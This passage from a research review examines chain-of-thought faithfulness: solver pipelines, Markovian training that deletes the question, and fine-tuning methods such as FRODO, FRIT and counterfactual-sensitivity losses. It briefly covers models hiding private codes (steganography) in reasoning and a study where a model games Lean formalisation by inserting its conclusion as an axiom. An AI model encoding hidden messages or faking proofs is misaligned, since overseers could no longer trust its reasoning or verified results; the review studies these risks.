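A stricter design gives the final step to a conventional solver instead of the language model. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had a model translate each question into a program, which a Python interpreter, logic engine or planning tool then ran, depending on the task.

One of their examples is a word problem. There are 3 cars in a parking lot and 2 more arrive. How many cars are in the lot? The model breaks the problem into subquestions, notes which depend on which, and writes code for each. The result looks roughly like this (the variable names are invented):

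```
# 1. How many cars are there in the beginning? (independent)
cars_start = 3
# 2. How many cars arrive? (independent)
cars_arrived = 2
# 3. How many cars are in the parking lot? (depends on 1 and 2)
answer = cars_start + cars_arrived
```

The interpreter runs the code and returns 5. It has no access to the question, so the answer is a fixed function of the program:

A = solver(C)

Both H(A | C) and I(Q; A | C) are then zero, so the program is sufficient and complete by construction. If the model had written a minus sign in the last line, the interpreter would have returned 1, even though the correct answer is 5. A reader could find the mistake in the program and know that it caused the wrong answer.

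The guarantee covers only the step from program to answer. Lyu and colleagues say the translation stage, in which the model writes the program, remains opaque. The model could still work out the total internally and write only `answer = 5`, which would run correctly without showing how the model got the total.

The comments are the part that most people can read, but the interpreter skips every line that begins with #, and nothing in the main experiments forced the comments to agree with the code. Removing them made little difference to accuracy on three of the four datasets tested. Accuracy dropped clearly on the fourth, which asks about family relationships, so the comments evidently helped the model write its program there.

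The solver's guarantee covers less when a question depends on factual knowledge, because the model supplies the facts from memory. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, for example, the model states the densities of pears and water, and the solver only compares them. A faulty program is also often right by luck when there are only two possible answers, as when the model correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success but included in its reasoning the false claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India.

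### Accuracy with a solver

Lyu and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. The figures below are accuracy in percent, with one response per question.

| Dataset | Kind of problem | Ordinary chain of thought | Program and solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Maths | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| SVAMP | Maths | 77.3 | 83.4 |
| MultiArith | Maths | 96.5 | 98.8 |
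| ASDiv | Maths | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| AQuA | Maths | 42.1 | 47.2 |
| SayCan | Planning for a kitchen robot | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| Date Understanding | Working out dates | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Sports Understanding | Plausibility of sports claims | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| CLUTRR | Family relationships | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| StrategyQA | General knowledge | 72.5 | 63.0 |

The solver version did better on nine of the ten, but the gains came largely from software that calculates reliably. In the team's ablation, the model wrote the same kind of program but had to state the answer itself. Accuracy fell by 50.8 points on GSM8K, to about 21%, which is far below ordinary reasoning. It also fell by 22.9 points on Date Understanding and 19.4 on CLUTRR. The team took the solver version's results as evidence that faithfulness improves performance, but those results show little about what a language model would lose or gain if it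 had to answer from its own text.

StrategyQA is the exception, where the method did slightly worse than answering with no reasoning (63.9%). Lyu and colleagues examined questions that ordinary reasoning got right and their method got wrong. Syntax errors made up 29% of these failures, probably because Codex had seen little of the logic language Datalog in training. Irrelevant subquestions made up another 17%. Many of these questions are also hard because they require facts that a solver cannot supply.

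*LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) divides the work the same way for logic puzzles. The language model writes out the facts, rules and query in a formal language, and one of four solvers does the deduction. If the solver returns an error message, the model can use it to revise what it wrote. The results below are for GPT-4 without these revisions.

| Dataset | Ordinary chain of thought (%) | Logic-LM (%) | Programs that ran (%) | Accuracy of those that ran (%) |
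|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 | 83.2 |
| ProofWriter | 68.1 | 79.7 | 99.0 | 79.6 |
| FOLIO | 70.6 | 78.9 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| LogicalDeduction | 75.3 | 87.6 | 100.0 | 87.6 |
| AR-LSAT | 35.1 | 43.0 | 32.6 | 60.0 |

On PrOntoQA, a set of artificial puzzles about fictional characters, every program ran, but about one in six still gave the wrong answer. The solver's deductions were valid, so the errors must have come from translating the puzzle or reading the result. Pan and colleagues describe one error in which GPT-4 confused "above" with "below" and gave the solver a reversed constraint.

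AR-LSAT, a set of analytical questions from the US law school admission test, shows the opposite problem. Two-thirds of the programs did not run. The system then fell back on ordinary chain of thought with the question visible, so the structural guarantee did not apply to most of its answers. Without the fallback, accuracy drops from 43.0% to 19.6%, which means that more than half of the correct answers came from the chain of thought that the solver was meant to replace.

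Error messages helped only with programs that would not run. On AR-LSAT, revision raised the share of programs that ran from 32.6% to 39.8%, but accuracy among those that ran fell from 60.0% to 58.8%. A solver can detect a malformed formula but not a well-formed one that misrepresents the question.

### Automatic translation in 2026

Researchers now call this translation step auto-formalisation, and its main obstacle is no longer faulty syntax but programs that misstate the problem. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the model draft up to 20 plans in ordinary language, each defining the variables and describing how every condition should become a constraint. The model turns each plan into a program, with up to two rounds of repairs, and the solver tests every answer option against each program. The system keeps a program only if exactly one option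 fits, then chooses the final answer by a vote across the remaining programs.

On AR-LSAT, this brought GPT-4 to 78.4% with no fallback, compared with 19.6% for Logic-LM. Most of the gain came from the filter, since 20 plans and a vote without it reached only 45.1%. The filter relies on each exam question having exactly one correct option. A program with contradictory constraints allows no options, and one that omits a constraint often allows several. This check would not be available for open-ended questions.

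A program can also pass the filter and still be wrong. GPT-4 failed on 51 of the 230 questions. On 19 of them, no program passed the filter. On 16, programs passed but all gave wrong answers, and on the other 16, a correct program passed but lost the vote.

Ni and colleagues also argue that too much repair can harm accuracy. With GPT-4o and a single program per question, accuracy fell from 45.7% to 36.5% when they allowed a third round of repair. But a third round can only affect programs that still fail after two, and these were fewer than 3% of the total, so most of the drop must be variation between runs.

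As models have improved, ordinary reasoning has closed much of its gap with solver programs. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.0% on AR-LSAT with ordinary reasoning and 93.8% with ten drafted programs. Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model from 2026, scored 95.7% and 95.4% respectively. Ni and colleagues found that nine of the 230 questions had wrong labels or mismatched text, so both Kimi scores are close to what a perfect solver would get. For a model this strong, routing every answer through a program barely lowers accuracy on this exam, but it takes far more computation. With GPT-4o, 20 drafts used about 125,000 tokens per question, compared with 2,000 for one ordinary chain of thought.

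*SymbolLKG* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) had more mixed results. It first converts the text into a graph of entities, rules and constraints, then chooses a solver to suit each problem. It reached 57.9% on AR-LSAT and 100% on PrOntoQA, but only 71.4% on FOLIO, whose problems experts wrote in natural language. The system runs on Llama 3.3 70B, while the baseline figures match those that Pan and colleagues published for GPT-4 in 2023, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

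Formal proof raises the same difficulty. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) gives an example in which a model writing in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, includes the desired conclusion among the axioms. The proof is valid and Lean accepts it, but the model has assumed what it was supposed to prove. The paper tests GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 under two procedures. In one, the model writes the translation into Lean and the proof together. In the other, the translation is locked before the model starts the proof. Locking prevents the model from changing the premises when the proof turns out to be hard, but the model still chooses them.

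Research on checking the translation itself is new. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) introduces Driftbench, apparently the first benchmark with controlled labels for formal statements that have drifted from the original wording. "Faithful" here means true to the source text, so even a perfect translation may reveal nothing about why the model chose it.

### Restriction without practice

Neither the decomposition experiments nor the solver pipelines used the results of working under the restriction to train the language model. Their accuracy figures therefore reflect both the loss of information and the model's lack of practice. A model that writes a subquestion that can't be answered on its own, or leaves a constraint out of a program, gets no training signal to correct the mistake. The text classifiers suggest that training could make a large difference, since changing how they were trained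 recovered much of the lost performance with extracts of the same length. But those classifiers only had to select words from existing text, whereas a language model has to write the text itself, and prompting experiments cannot show how well it would learn to do that.

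## Training a model to answer from its reasoning text alone

Scott Viteri, Max Lamparth and two colleagues at Stanford University trained a language model to answer from its reasoning text alone, which the decomposition and solver experiments did not do. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, first posted in 2024 and heavily revised since, a model reads Q and writes C. The software then deletes Q, and the same model reads C from scratch and predicts the answer. Unlike masking, deletion leaves the model with only the text of C. The restriction also applies after training.

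The team aims for what they call informativeness, a more modest goal than faithfulness. Informativeness is how much a text helps a particular reader predict what comes next. An experimenter can measure it without understanding the model's internals. In the general framework, a model works through a document piece by piece, updates a short note after each piece and predicts the next piece from the note alone. In the simplest case, the pieces are a question and its answer, and C is the note.

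### The reward and the update

Write Y for the correct answer, p for the model in training and p₀ for a frozen copy of the original model. The frozen copy writes its own reasoning about each question, C′, which serves as a baseline. The reward for a chain of thought C is

R = ln p(Y | C) − ln p₀(Y | C′)

In an invented example, the frozen copy gives the correct answer a probability of 20% after reading C′, and the model in training gives it 60% after reading C. R is then ln 3, or about 1.10.

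This reward is graded, unlike an outcome reward, so a text that raises the probability of the correct answer from 5% to 30% earns credit even though the model would still usually answer wrongly. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), which covers several rewards of this type, points out that they can be computed in one pass through the network. The model doesn't have to sample an answer, so these rewards could work for any question with a reference answer.

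Training follows a GRPO pattern. The software computes R for each chain in a batch, with the question removed, and standardises the rewards into advantages. If four chains give the correct answer probabilities of 60%, 30%, 30% and 10%, their advantages are about +1.24, +0.16, +0.16 and −1.55. When all the chains in a batch answer the same question, they have the same baseline term, so subtracting the mean removes it, and it affects the reported reward but not the advantages.

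One network both writes C and reads it, so a change to its parameters alters the expected reward in two ways. The product rule separates them:

∇E[R] = E[R · ∇ ln p(C | Q)] + E[∇ ln p(Y | C)]

The first term makes high-reward chains more probable, and in practice it uses the advantage in place of R. The second term trains the network to predict the correct answer from the chains it has just written, much like supervised fine-tuning on examples with the questions removed. The frozen copy adds nothing to the second term because its parameters never change. Viteri and colleagues give the two terms equal weight.

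### Safeguards against private codes

The usual KL penalty, here with a weight of 0.1, is one safeguard against steganography. Viteri and colleagues explain it in terms of data compression. An efficient code uses more bits for improbable text, so the penalty lowers the model's score for odd wording, while the reward raises it for making the answer predictable. As the example of "red" and "Red" showed, small signals can still increase the model's overall score under a penalty of this size.

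The other safeguard is a limit on the length of C, from 50 to 150 tokens depending on the task. In an early version of the paper, the team acknowledges that the argument for a limit requires C to be shorter than the text it has to predict, since otherwise the model could write that text into C. C is shorter when the model continues a Wikipedia article, where it has 50 tokens of reasoning to predict the next 100, but not when it answers exam questions with short answers. The team reports that the model still wrote out its working on these questions, and suggests that it could not easily have found the answers otherwise.

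The revised method also removed a safeguard. In the early version, a frozen copy of the original model answered, so C had to work for a reader that could not adapt to it. In the revised version, the reader and writer are trained together, and the KL penalty applies only to the writing. Training could in principle produce a convention that the original model could not interpret, which makes the tests with other models as readers, described below, more important.

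### What changes in the text

One training example is a sum of fifteen numbers, 1 + 47 + 35 + ... + 66 + 92 + 78. The frozen copy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, generated advice to add the numbers one at a time, along with mentions of mental arithmetic and the commutative property. It ran out of tokens mid-sentence without having added anything.

The trained model kept a running total:

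1 + 47 = 48
48 + 35 = 83
…
683 + 78 = 761

It then gave the correct answer, 761, and filled the remaining space with a stray remark that began "Spoiler". All fifteen numbers appear in the text, so a reader who had never seen the question could check every step, which is about the best result the method could produce.

A word problem from GSM8K shows a similar change. The largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the task is to find the difference between their weights. The frozen copy's text ended at the equation 10x = 120. The trained model divided 120 by 10, subtracted 12 from 120 and gave 108. On a Wikipedia passage about cell death, the frozen copy commented on the formal style, while the trained model wrote a condensed version of the passage.

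In all three cases, the model learned, among other things, to fit the relevant content into a small space. The frozen copy could probably have solved the frog problem with a few more lines. The improvements over the untrained model therefore come from both better reasoning and better use of a tight limit, and we can't tell from them how much each contributed.

### Accuracy with the question hidden

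To measure the loss in accuracy, Viteri and colleagues trained a second Llama with the same settings but left the question in its context, so its reward used p(Y | Q, C).

| Task | Limit on C (tokens) | Before training (%) | Trained, question hidden (%) | Trained, question visible (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 100 | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 | −6.2 |
| MMLU | 150 | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 | −13.2 |
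| ARC-Challenge | 50 | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 | +1.3 |
| SVAMP | 50 | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 | −1.0 |
| Fifteen-number addition | 150 | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | +1.0 |
| Mean | | 19.2 | 66.6 | 70.2 | −3.6 |

Hiding the question lowers performance by 3.6 points on average, and MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, accounts for nearly three-quarters of the drop. Without MMLU, the average drop would be 1.2 points. The drops on MMLU and GSM8K exceed the paper's confidence intervals, but the other three tasks show no measurable difference.

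The 6.2-point gap on GSM8K is between two separately trained models and could be partly luck, though the MMLU gap is harder to dismiss. The intervals are about as wide as one would expect from the limited number of test questions alone, so they seem to leave out variation between training runs, which can be large. In the early version of the paper, which used a different algorithm, three runs on GSM8K with the question hidden reached 58.2%, 62.9% and 69.1%.

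It is unclear why the restricted model loses so much performance on MMLU. Perhaps many MMLU questions are easier to answer by recognising the right option than by arguing for it. A model that sees the question can compare the options as it answers, whereas the restricted model must commit to one while writing C. The restricted model lost nothing on ARC-Challenge, whose science questions are also multiple-choice and rely on recall, but those questions are easier, which may explain the difference. Lack of space is an unlikely cause, because the model sees the four options while writing C and needs only to record a letter.

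The training procedure may be part of the explanation, as the other versions of the method suggest. All figures below are percent accuracy with the question hidden.

| Task | Full method | Without the answer-prediction gradient | Expert iteration | Without normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 57.1 | 62.2 | 61.6 | 56.2 |
| MMLU | 55.5 | 46.6 | 53.2 | 62.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.9 | 79.3 | 65.6 | 74.8 |
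| SVAMP | 42.3 | 40.7 | 38.7 | 43.3 |
| Fifteen-number addition | 98.0 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 99.0 |
| Mean | 66.6 | 62.0 | 59.0 | 67.2 |

Expert iteration, which trains only on chains whose reward is well above the running average, did worst overall. Removing the second gradient term, which trains the model to answer from its own chains, lowered scores by 4.6 points on average and by 17 on addition. The drop on addition may occur because a reader that isn't trained on the task can't learn the answer format. In the early version, up to 90% of the chains contained the correct sum, but the frozen reader gave each digit of the answer a probability of only about 50%, because its predictions were spread across different kinds of text that could follow the word "Answer:".

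Leaving out normalisation raised MMLU to 62.8%, more than halving the gap to the model that sees the question. On GSM8K, the version without the answer-prediction gradient scored 62.2%, about one point below that model. Comparing the best restricted version for each task with a single unrestricted one would be unfair, but hiding the question can't be the whole reason for either gap if changing the training recipe closes most of it.

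Training collapsed on GSM8K and SVAMP, with accuracy falling to zero, when each reward was compared with a running average of past rewards instead of with its own batch.

On Wikipedia text, the restricted model predicted the continuation better than the unrestricted one, with an average log-likelihood of −2.56 against −2.90 (higher is better). Seeing the passage could not make an ideal predictor worse, so this result must come from imperfect training. The Wikipedia results also call for caution because, in the early version of the paper, training on Wikipedia raised the share of correctly predicted tokens from 8.2% to 10.5%, but an ordinary Llama with no context scored 16.9%. The team attributes the low figures to the unusual prompt format.

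### Damaging the reasoning

Viteri and colleagues then damaged the reasoning text of both trained models and compared how much accuracy each lost. They replaced random characters, deleted random tokens, replaced digits, or cut text from the end or the beginning, at five levels of severity from 20% to 100%. The table gives the extra loss, in percentage points, for the model that could not see the question.

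| Task | Characters replaced | Tokens deleted | Digits replaced | End cut | Beginning cut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 32.0 | 42.4 | −0.4 | 6.9 | 43.9 | 25.0 |
| SVAMP | 15.4 | 20.4 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 11.2 |
| GSM8K | 5.9 | 6.9 | −1.3 | 10.5 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| MMLU | 5.6 | 12.4 | 0.4 | 3.8 | −0.1 | 4.4 |
| Fifteen-number addition | −1.6 | −0.3 | −4.3 | 0.1 | −1.6 | −1.5 |
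| All tasks | 11.5 | 16.4 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 10.2 | 8.9 |

The restricted model lost 8.9 points more on average. The version published at ICLR 2026 presents such results as evidence of stronger causal reliance on the reasoning. The restricted model does rely on its reasoning more, but much of that reliance follows from the design. Once all of C is removed, the restricted model has no information about the question and can only guess, while its counterpart can still read the question and answer directly. The restricted model would therefore lose more even if training had not improved its reasoning.

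The differences between tasks fit this explanation. Lanham and colleagues had found that answers to ARC questions barely depend on the reasoning, so a model that can see such a question should lose little when its reasoning disappears. ARC-Challenge does show the largest gap. On the addition task, both models seem to need the written steps. Replacing a fifth of the characters in the reasoning eliminated roughly half of both models' correct answers. Seeing the question did not help the unrestricted model and may have hurt it slightly. The team suggests that this model had trouble reconciling the intact numbers in the question with the garbled sums in the reasoning. The gap therefore depends heavily on how well the comparison model performs without its reasoning.

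The early version of the paper avoided this problem by comparing trained reasoning with untrained reasoning, with the original passage hidden in both cases, but its test has a different flaw. Let k be the log-probability that the reader gives to the correct answer when it sees only noise. With the text completely destroyed, the extra loss for the trained reasoning is

[ln p(Y | C) − k] − [ln p(Y | C′) − k] = ln p(Y | C) − ln p(Y | C′)

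The right-hand side is the reward that training maximised, so at full severity the test only confirms that training worked. Lower severities are more informative, although the more a text helps, the more of that help the test can remove.

Tests that remove the reasoning can also mislead when neither model is restricted. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Yet when they blocked access to the reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's answers shifted more, so this measure ranked the two models in the wrong order.

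Damage that changes content but leaves the rest of the text readable is more informative, and the digit replacements, which come closest to that, produced an average difference of only 0.5 points. Reasoning about science or history may contain few digits to replace, but GSM8K chains contain many, and on GSM8K the model that could see the question lost slightly more. On arithmetic problems, ordinary training with the question visible seems to make a model depend on the written numbers about as much as hiding the question does.

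On ARC-Challenge, cutting text from the beginning lowered the restricted model's score by 43.9 points more than its counterpart's, but cutting from the end lowered it by only 6.9 points more. The information that determines the answer must therefore be mostly near the start of C, possibly because the model names its choice first and uses the rest of its 50 tokens to justify it. If so, the answer would depend completely on the text, but the argument after the first few words would not affect it. GSM8K shows the reverse pattern, as expected if the model calculates first and states the result at the end.

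### Other models as readers

Viteri and colleagues gave Llama's GSM8K reasoning to Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, to check whether it contained a code that only Llama could read. As training went on, the reasoning made the correct answer more probable for all three models as well as for Llama. The team argues that GPT-2 could not have decoded a sophisticated hidden message.

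This is good evidence against a private code, but it does not show that the readers followed the reasoning. In the early version of the paper, the share of GSM8K chains containing the correct answer word for word rose during training. GPT-2 could copy the number at the end of the text without understanding the problem.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, took reasoning written by three stronger models, cut it into ten segments, and showed progressively more of it to four weaker models along with the question. They recorded when each weaker model, made to answer immediately, first got a problem right. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 94.5% of these first successes came only once the text had stated the answer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 64.4% came before that point, probably because the weaker models already knew some of the material.

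The result on AIME changed when the weaker models could continue the reasoning themselves, with 88.1% of first successes coming before the answer appeared. Partial reasoning evidently helps another model if that model can continue it. A better test of Markovian training would cut each chain just before it states the answer, keep the question hidden and have a different model finish the reasoning.

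A reader's ability to reach the answer from the reasoning also doesn't show that the original model reached it that way. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) treats transfer between models as related to faithfulness but distinct from it. Some of what reasoning conveys is also specific to the model that wrote it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Llama's reasoning improved a judge's predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, but improved predictions of other models' answers by only 18.2 on average. Those chains came from ordinary models, so the comparison suggests how much might be lost in transfer but doesn't measure the loss from Markovian training.

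### Small models, short chains and low baselines

The accuracy comparison covers one model, which has 8 billion parameters and writes at most 150 tokens, about a paragraph. Current reasoning models are far larger and often write thousands of tokens before they answer.

The scores before training are also strikingly low. The untrained Llama got 21.4% on MMLU, where random guessing among the four options would get 25%. On GSM8K, it started at 35.9% in the early version of the paper, with a limit of 150 tokens, and at 19.6% in the revised version, with a limit of 100. Qwen3 4B, a smaller model the team also tested, started at 13.0% on GSM8K's grade-school problems, but Cheng and colleagues measured 70% for it on the much harder AIME when it could write out its reasoning in full.

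Some of the scores after training are also low. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, Codex scored higher on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, than on GSM8K. Here the trained Llama scored lower on SVAMP than on GSM8K, with or without the question in its context, perhaps because it had only 50 tokens to work with. On ARC-Challenge, the score after Markovian training was 79.9%. Wang and colleagues, using a different set-up, measured 85.6% for Llama 3.1 8B with the question deleted.

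These comparisons cast more doubt on the large gains over the untrained model than on the estimated loss of accuracy, because the two trained models worked under the same limits. But the loss could well differ with longer reasoning. More space would let the restricted model restate every condition in the question, which should help it. But it would also allow harder problems, on which a model may need to reread the question's exact wording many times.

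Results for other models are limited. Markovian training raised Qwen3 4B from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K, from 39.8% to 85.0% on ARC-Challenge and from 31.8% to 60.5% on MMLU. Qwen gained only about three points on SVAMP and went from 0% to 0.5% on the addition task, which Llama nearly mastered. The paper reports no results for a Qwen model trained with the question visible, so these figures don't show how much accuracy is lost by hiding it.

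No one seems to have published an independent replication, although one would be cheap for this field. The code is public, a training run takes about ten hours, and Viteri and colleagues estimate that they spent about $20,000 on computing in total.

They also do not claim that the reasoning is fully faithful, since the model could still rationalise, but they consider this unlikely in practice because of the KL penalty and the length limit. Neither would do much to prevent it on an easy question, where a plausible justification is short and natural. The fifteen-number sums are more convincing, because even the model that could see the question lost about half of its correct answers when the team garbled a fifth of the characters in its reasoning. This suggests that it could not reliably work out the sums from the question alone.

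The early version of the paper describes interpretability as relative to a reader, and an appendix discusses the future possibility of training models to write messages that help a person predict what will happen next. So far, all the readers have been language models, and the team leaves studies with people to future work.

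## Fine-tuning on edited reasoning and masking the question

Markovian training uses reinforcement learning to find reasoning that can replace the deleted question. Supervised fine-tuning is simpler, and it can use examples that a model would rarely produce on its own, pairing the same question with different reasoning and a different answer. Most supervised methods leave the question visible and rely on training data alone. CASE, the most recent of them, also masks the question while the model answers.

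### Imitating the most faithful chains

A developer could find chains of thought on which the model's answer already depends and train the model to write more like them. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Each model answered a set of training questions, and the team scored every chain with a version of the early-answering test that tracks the probability of the final answer as more of the chain is included. They then fine-tuned each model on its highest-scoring chains.

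Fine-tuning on selected chains raised GPT-3.5's average LogiQA score from 0.40 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy went from 47% to 43%, each with an uncertainty of about five points. Fine-tuning on all of the model's chains raised the score to 0.49, so selection added very little. On AQuA, no version of the training changed GPT-3.5's score significantly. Llama did slightly worse on LogiQA after training on selected chains (0.44) than on all of them (0.48).

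Llama scored highest on these two tasks, 0.68 on AQuA and 0.65 on LogiQA, after training on bare question-and-answer pairs. Such data can hardly have taught the model to use its reasoning, so the scores must partly reflect something else, perhaps a change in the model's confidence before it has read the whole chain. Ley and colleagues concluded that the gains from fine-tuning were marginal and did not carry over between datasets. Putting faithful examples in the prompt or editing the model's internal activations did no better.

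### Pairing one question with two lines of reasoning

Training only on examples of good reasoning doesn't show a model what should happen when the reasoning changes. FRODO, the training method that Paul and colleagues developed alongside their measures of direct and indirect effects, adds examples with altered reasoning. It uses two small models, one to write the reasoning and one to answer. GPT-3 supplied the training data, which consists of correct reasoning for each question, counterfactual reasoning that leads to a different answer, and irrelevant reasoning.

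The first model learns to write through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way to train on pairs of texts without a separate reward model. Write C⁺ for the preferred reasoning, C⁻ for the rejected reasoning and p₀ for a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The loss is

−ln σ( β ln[p(C⁺ | Q) / p₀(C⁺ | Q)] − β ln[p(C⁻ | Q) / p₀(C⁻ | Q)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred text becomes twice as probable and the rejected text half as probable, then with FRODO's β of 0.25 the loss falls to 0.53.

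The second model reads the question and the reasoning. One of the team's examples asks whether a wandering albatross could fly from Bucharest to New York without a rest. The correct reasoning C notes that the bird can cover 15,000 km and the distance is 7,670 km. The counterfactual reasoning C′ supposes that the distance is more than 15,000 km. Training combines three losses:

1. −ln p(yes | Q, C), which teaches the model to answer correctly from correct reasoning.
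2. −ln p(no | Q, C′), which teaches it to give the other answer when the reasoning implies it.
3. max(0, 1 − [h(yes | Q, C) − h(yes | Q, C′)]), where h is the model's raw score for an answer. This loss disappears once "yes" scores at least one unit higher with the correct reasoning than with the counterfactual.

(The paper prints the last formula with the opposite sign, which would push the scores the wrong way, so this is presumably a misprint.)

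Paul and colleagues compared FRODO with ordinary fine-tuning, in which one model learns to imitate GPT-3's reasoning and another learns to answer from it. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ordinary fine-tuning first and FRODO second.

| Base model | StrategyQA | QuaRel | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large (770 million parameters) | 63.6 → 68.4 | 77.7 → 83.4 | 65.5 → 70.2 | 59.4 → 64.2 |
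| T5-3B | 65.1 → 82.1 | 84.2 → 93.5 | 73.3 → 80.1 | 72.0 → 75.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 79.4 → 81.5 | 68.4 → 73.5 | 62.8 → 71.4 | 54.6 → 63.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.2 → 81.9 | 70.8 → 78.2 | 83.5 → 84.9 | 70.1 → 72.3 |

FRODO was more accurate in all 16 comparisons, by an average of 6 points. The gain in dependence was smaller. For T5-3B, the indirect effect rose from 32.2 to 39.9 points on StrategyQA and from 29.2 to 31.2 on QuaRel, a set of questions about how one physical quantity affects another. The training loss on counterfactual reasoning contributed most, and without it the indirect effect on StrategyQA fell to 34.6. Paul and colleagues also found that the reasoning for multiple-choice questions often contained the answer, and that ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to copy it.

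The FRODO paper did not report the direct effect after training. Wang and colleagues later used FRODO as a baseline for their own method, CASE, and measured how often swapping the question changed the answers of models trained with FRODO. On ARC-Challenge, FRODO cut this rate for Llama 3.1 8B from 32.4% to 8.6%, but accuracy dropped from 86.2% to 81.4%. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 38.2% to 46.6% and accuracy dropped from 91.8% to 87.6%. Wang and colleagues may have tuned FRODO less carefully than CASE, but these results give little reason to expect FRODO's early gains to carry over to newer models.

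### Replacing single steps

In *FRIT*, Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs from the model's own reasoning instead of a larger model's. Their procedure tests each step in turn by replacing it with an unrelated fact and letting the model continue from there. The facts come from a collection of 350,000 and are rewritten in the style of the original step. If the answer changes, the step counts as causally important and stays. If not, the procedure discards the original step and everything after it, and the model writes a new continuation that reaches the original answer. This repeats until every step passes.

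The result is the preferred text in a DPO pair, and the rejected text is the original chain with one random step replaced by an irrelevant fact. Whether a step matters depends on the model's current parameters, so these labels become outdated as training changes the model. The team calls this faithfulness drift, and to counter it they rebuilt the pairs before each of three rounds, using 480 prompts per round.

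| Model and task | Important steps before (%) | Important steps after (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 63.2 ± 0.8 | 66.6 ± 0.3 | 35.0 ± 0.8 | 42.6 ± 1.1 |
| Mistral 7B, SVAMP | 43.9 ± 1.0 | 45.4 ± 1.2 | 82.0 ± 1.4 | 82.2 ± 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B, StrategyQA | 83.9 ± 0.7 | 84.7 ± 0.9 | 27.4 ± 1.0 | 29.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 32.9 ± 2.6 | 33.6 ± 5.0 | 91.4 ± 1.0 | 96.0 ± 0.5 |
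| Qwen3-8B, SVAMP | 26.9 ± 3.1 | 27.3 ± 3.2 | 95.5 ± 0.9 | 96.0 ± 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 39.6 ± 4.6 | 41.1 ± 2.4 | 44.0 ± 7.5 | 50.0 ± 7.5 |

The share of important steps rose in every row, but only the first increase is clearly larger than the standard errors. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that greater faithfulness raised accuracy. But Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K rose 4.6 points with almost no change in faithfulness, so another explanation seems more likely. For example, the rejected texts all contain an irrelevant statement, so a model could improve just by learning to stay on topic.

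The test is also noisy. The models sampled text randomly, so a new continuation can end in a different answer even if the replaced step did not matter, and the test does not correct for this. Mistral's accuracy was below 30% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions where guessing would get about half right. Many of its replies there were probably not usable answers, which would also inflate the share of steps that seem to matter.

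### Penalising answers that survive an edit

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, put the test for dependence directly into the loss. During training, the model writes reasoning C, and a second model makes a small edit that breaks its logic, such as changing a plus sign to a minus sign, to give C′. If an automatic checker confirms that C was valid and C′ is not, the loss becomes

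−ln p(Y | Q, C) − λ · KL( p(· | Q, C) ‖ p(· | Q, C′) )

The first term rewards the correct answer, and the second rewards the model for changing its answer probabilities after the edit. If a model gives the answer 12 a probability of 95% before the edit and 94% afterwards, the divergence is about 0.001. If the probability falls to 10%, the divergence is about 2, which lowers the loss by about 1 with the team's λ of 0.5. The second term has no upper limit and does not specify what the new answer should be, whereas FRODO trains the model towards the answer that the altered reasoning implies.

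The team measured how often such an edit changes the answer to a question the model had answered correctly. For Llama 2 13B on GSM8K, this happened on 22.4% of those questions after ordinary fine-tuning and 85.1% with the new loss, while accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.5%. On HotpotQA, the share rose from 25.1% to 84.6% and accuracy fell by 0.9 points. On ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles, the share rose from 19.8% to 82.3% and accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

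These are by far the largest gains from any method that leaves the question visible, but the measure applies the same kind of edit that the training rewards. On kinds of edit that the training left out, the share was still 64–76%. The team's own example shows a more basic problem. Jessie has 20 dollars and buys 4 packs of crayons at 2 dollars each, and the reasoning ends with "20 - 8 = 12". The edit changes this to "20 + 8 = 12". The ordinary model still answers 12, which the team treats as proof that it did not use its reasoning, while the new model answers 28. But the edited text still gives the result as 12, so a model that copied its answer from the text would fail the test. The new model has learned to redo the last calculation, which is useful but not the same as relying on the text as written.

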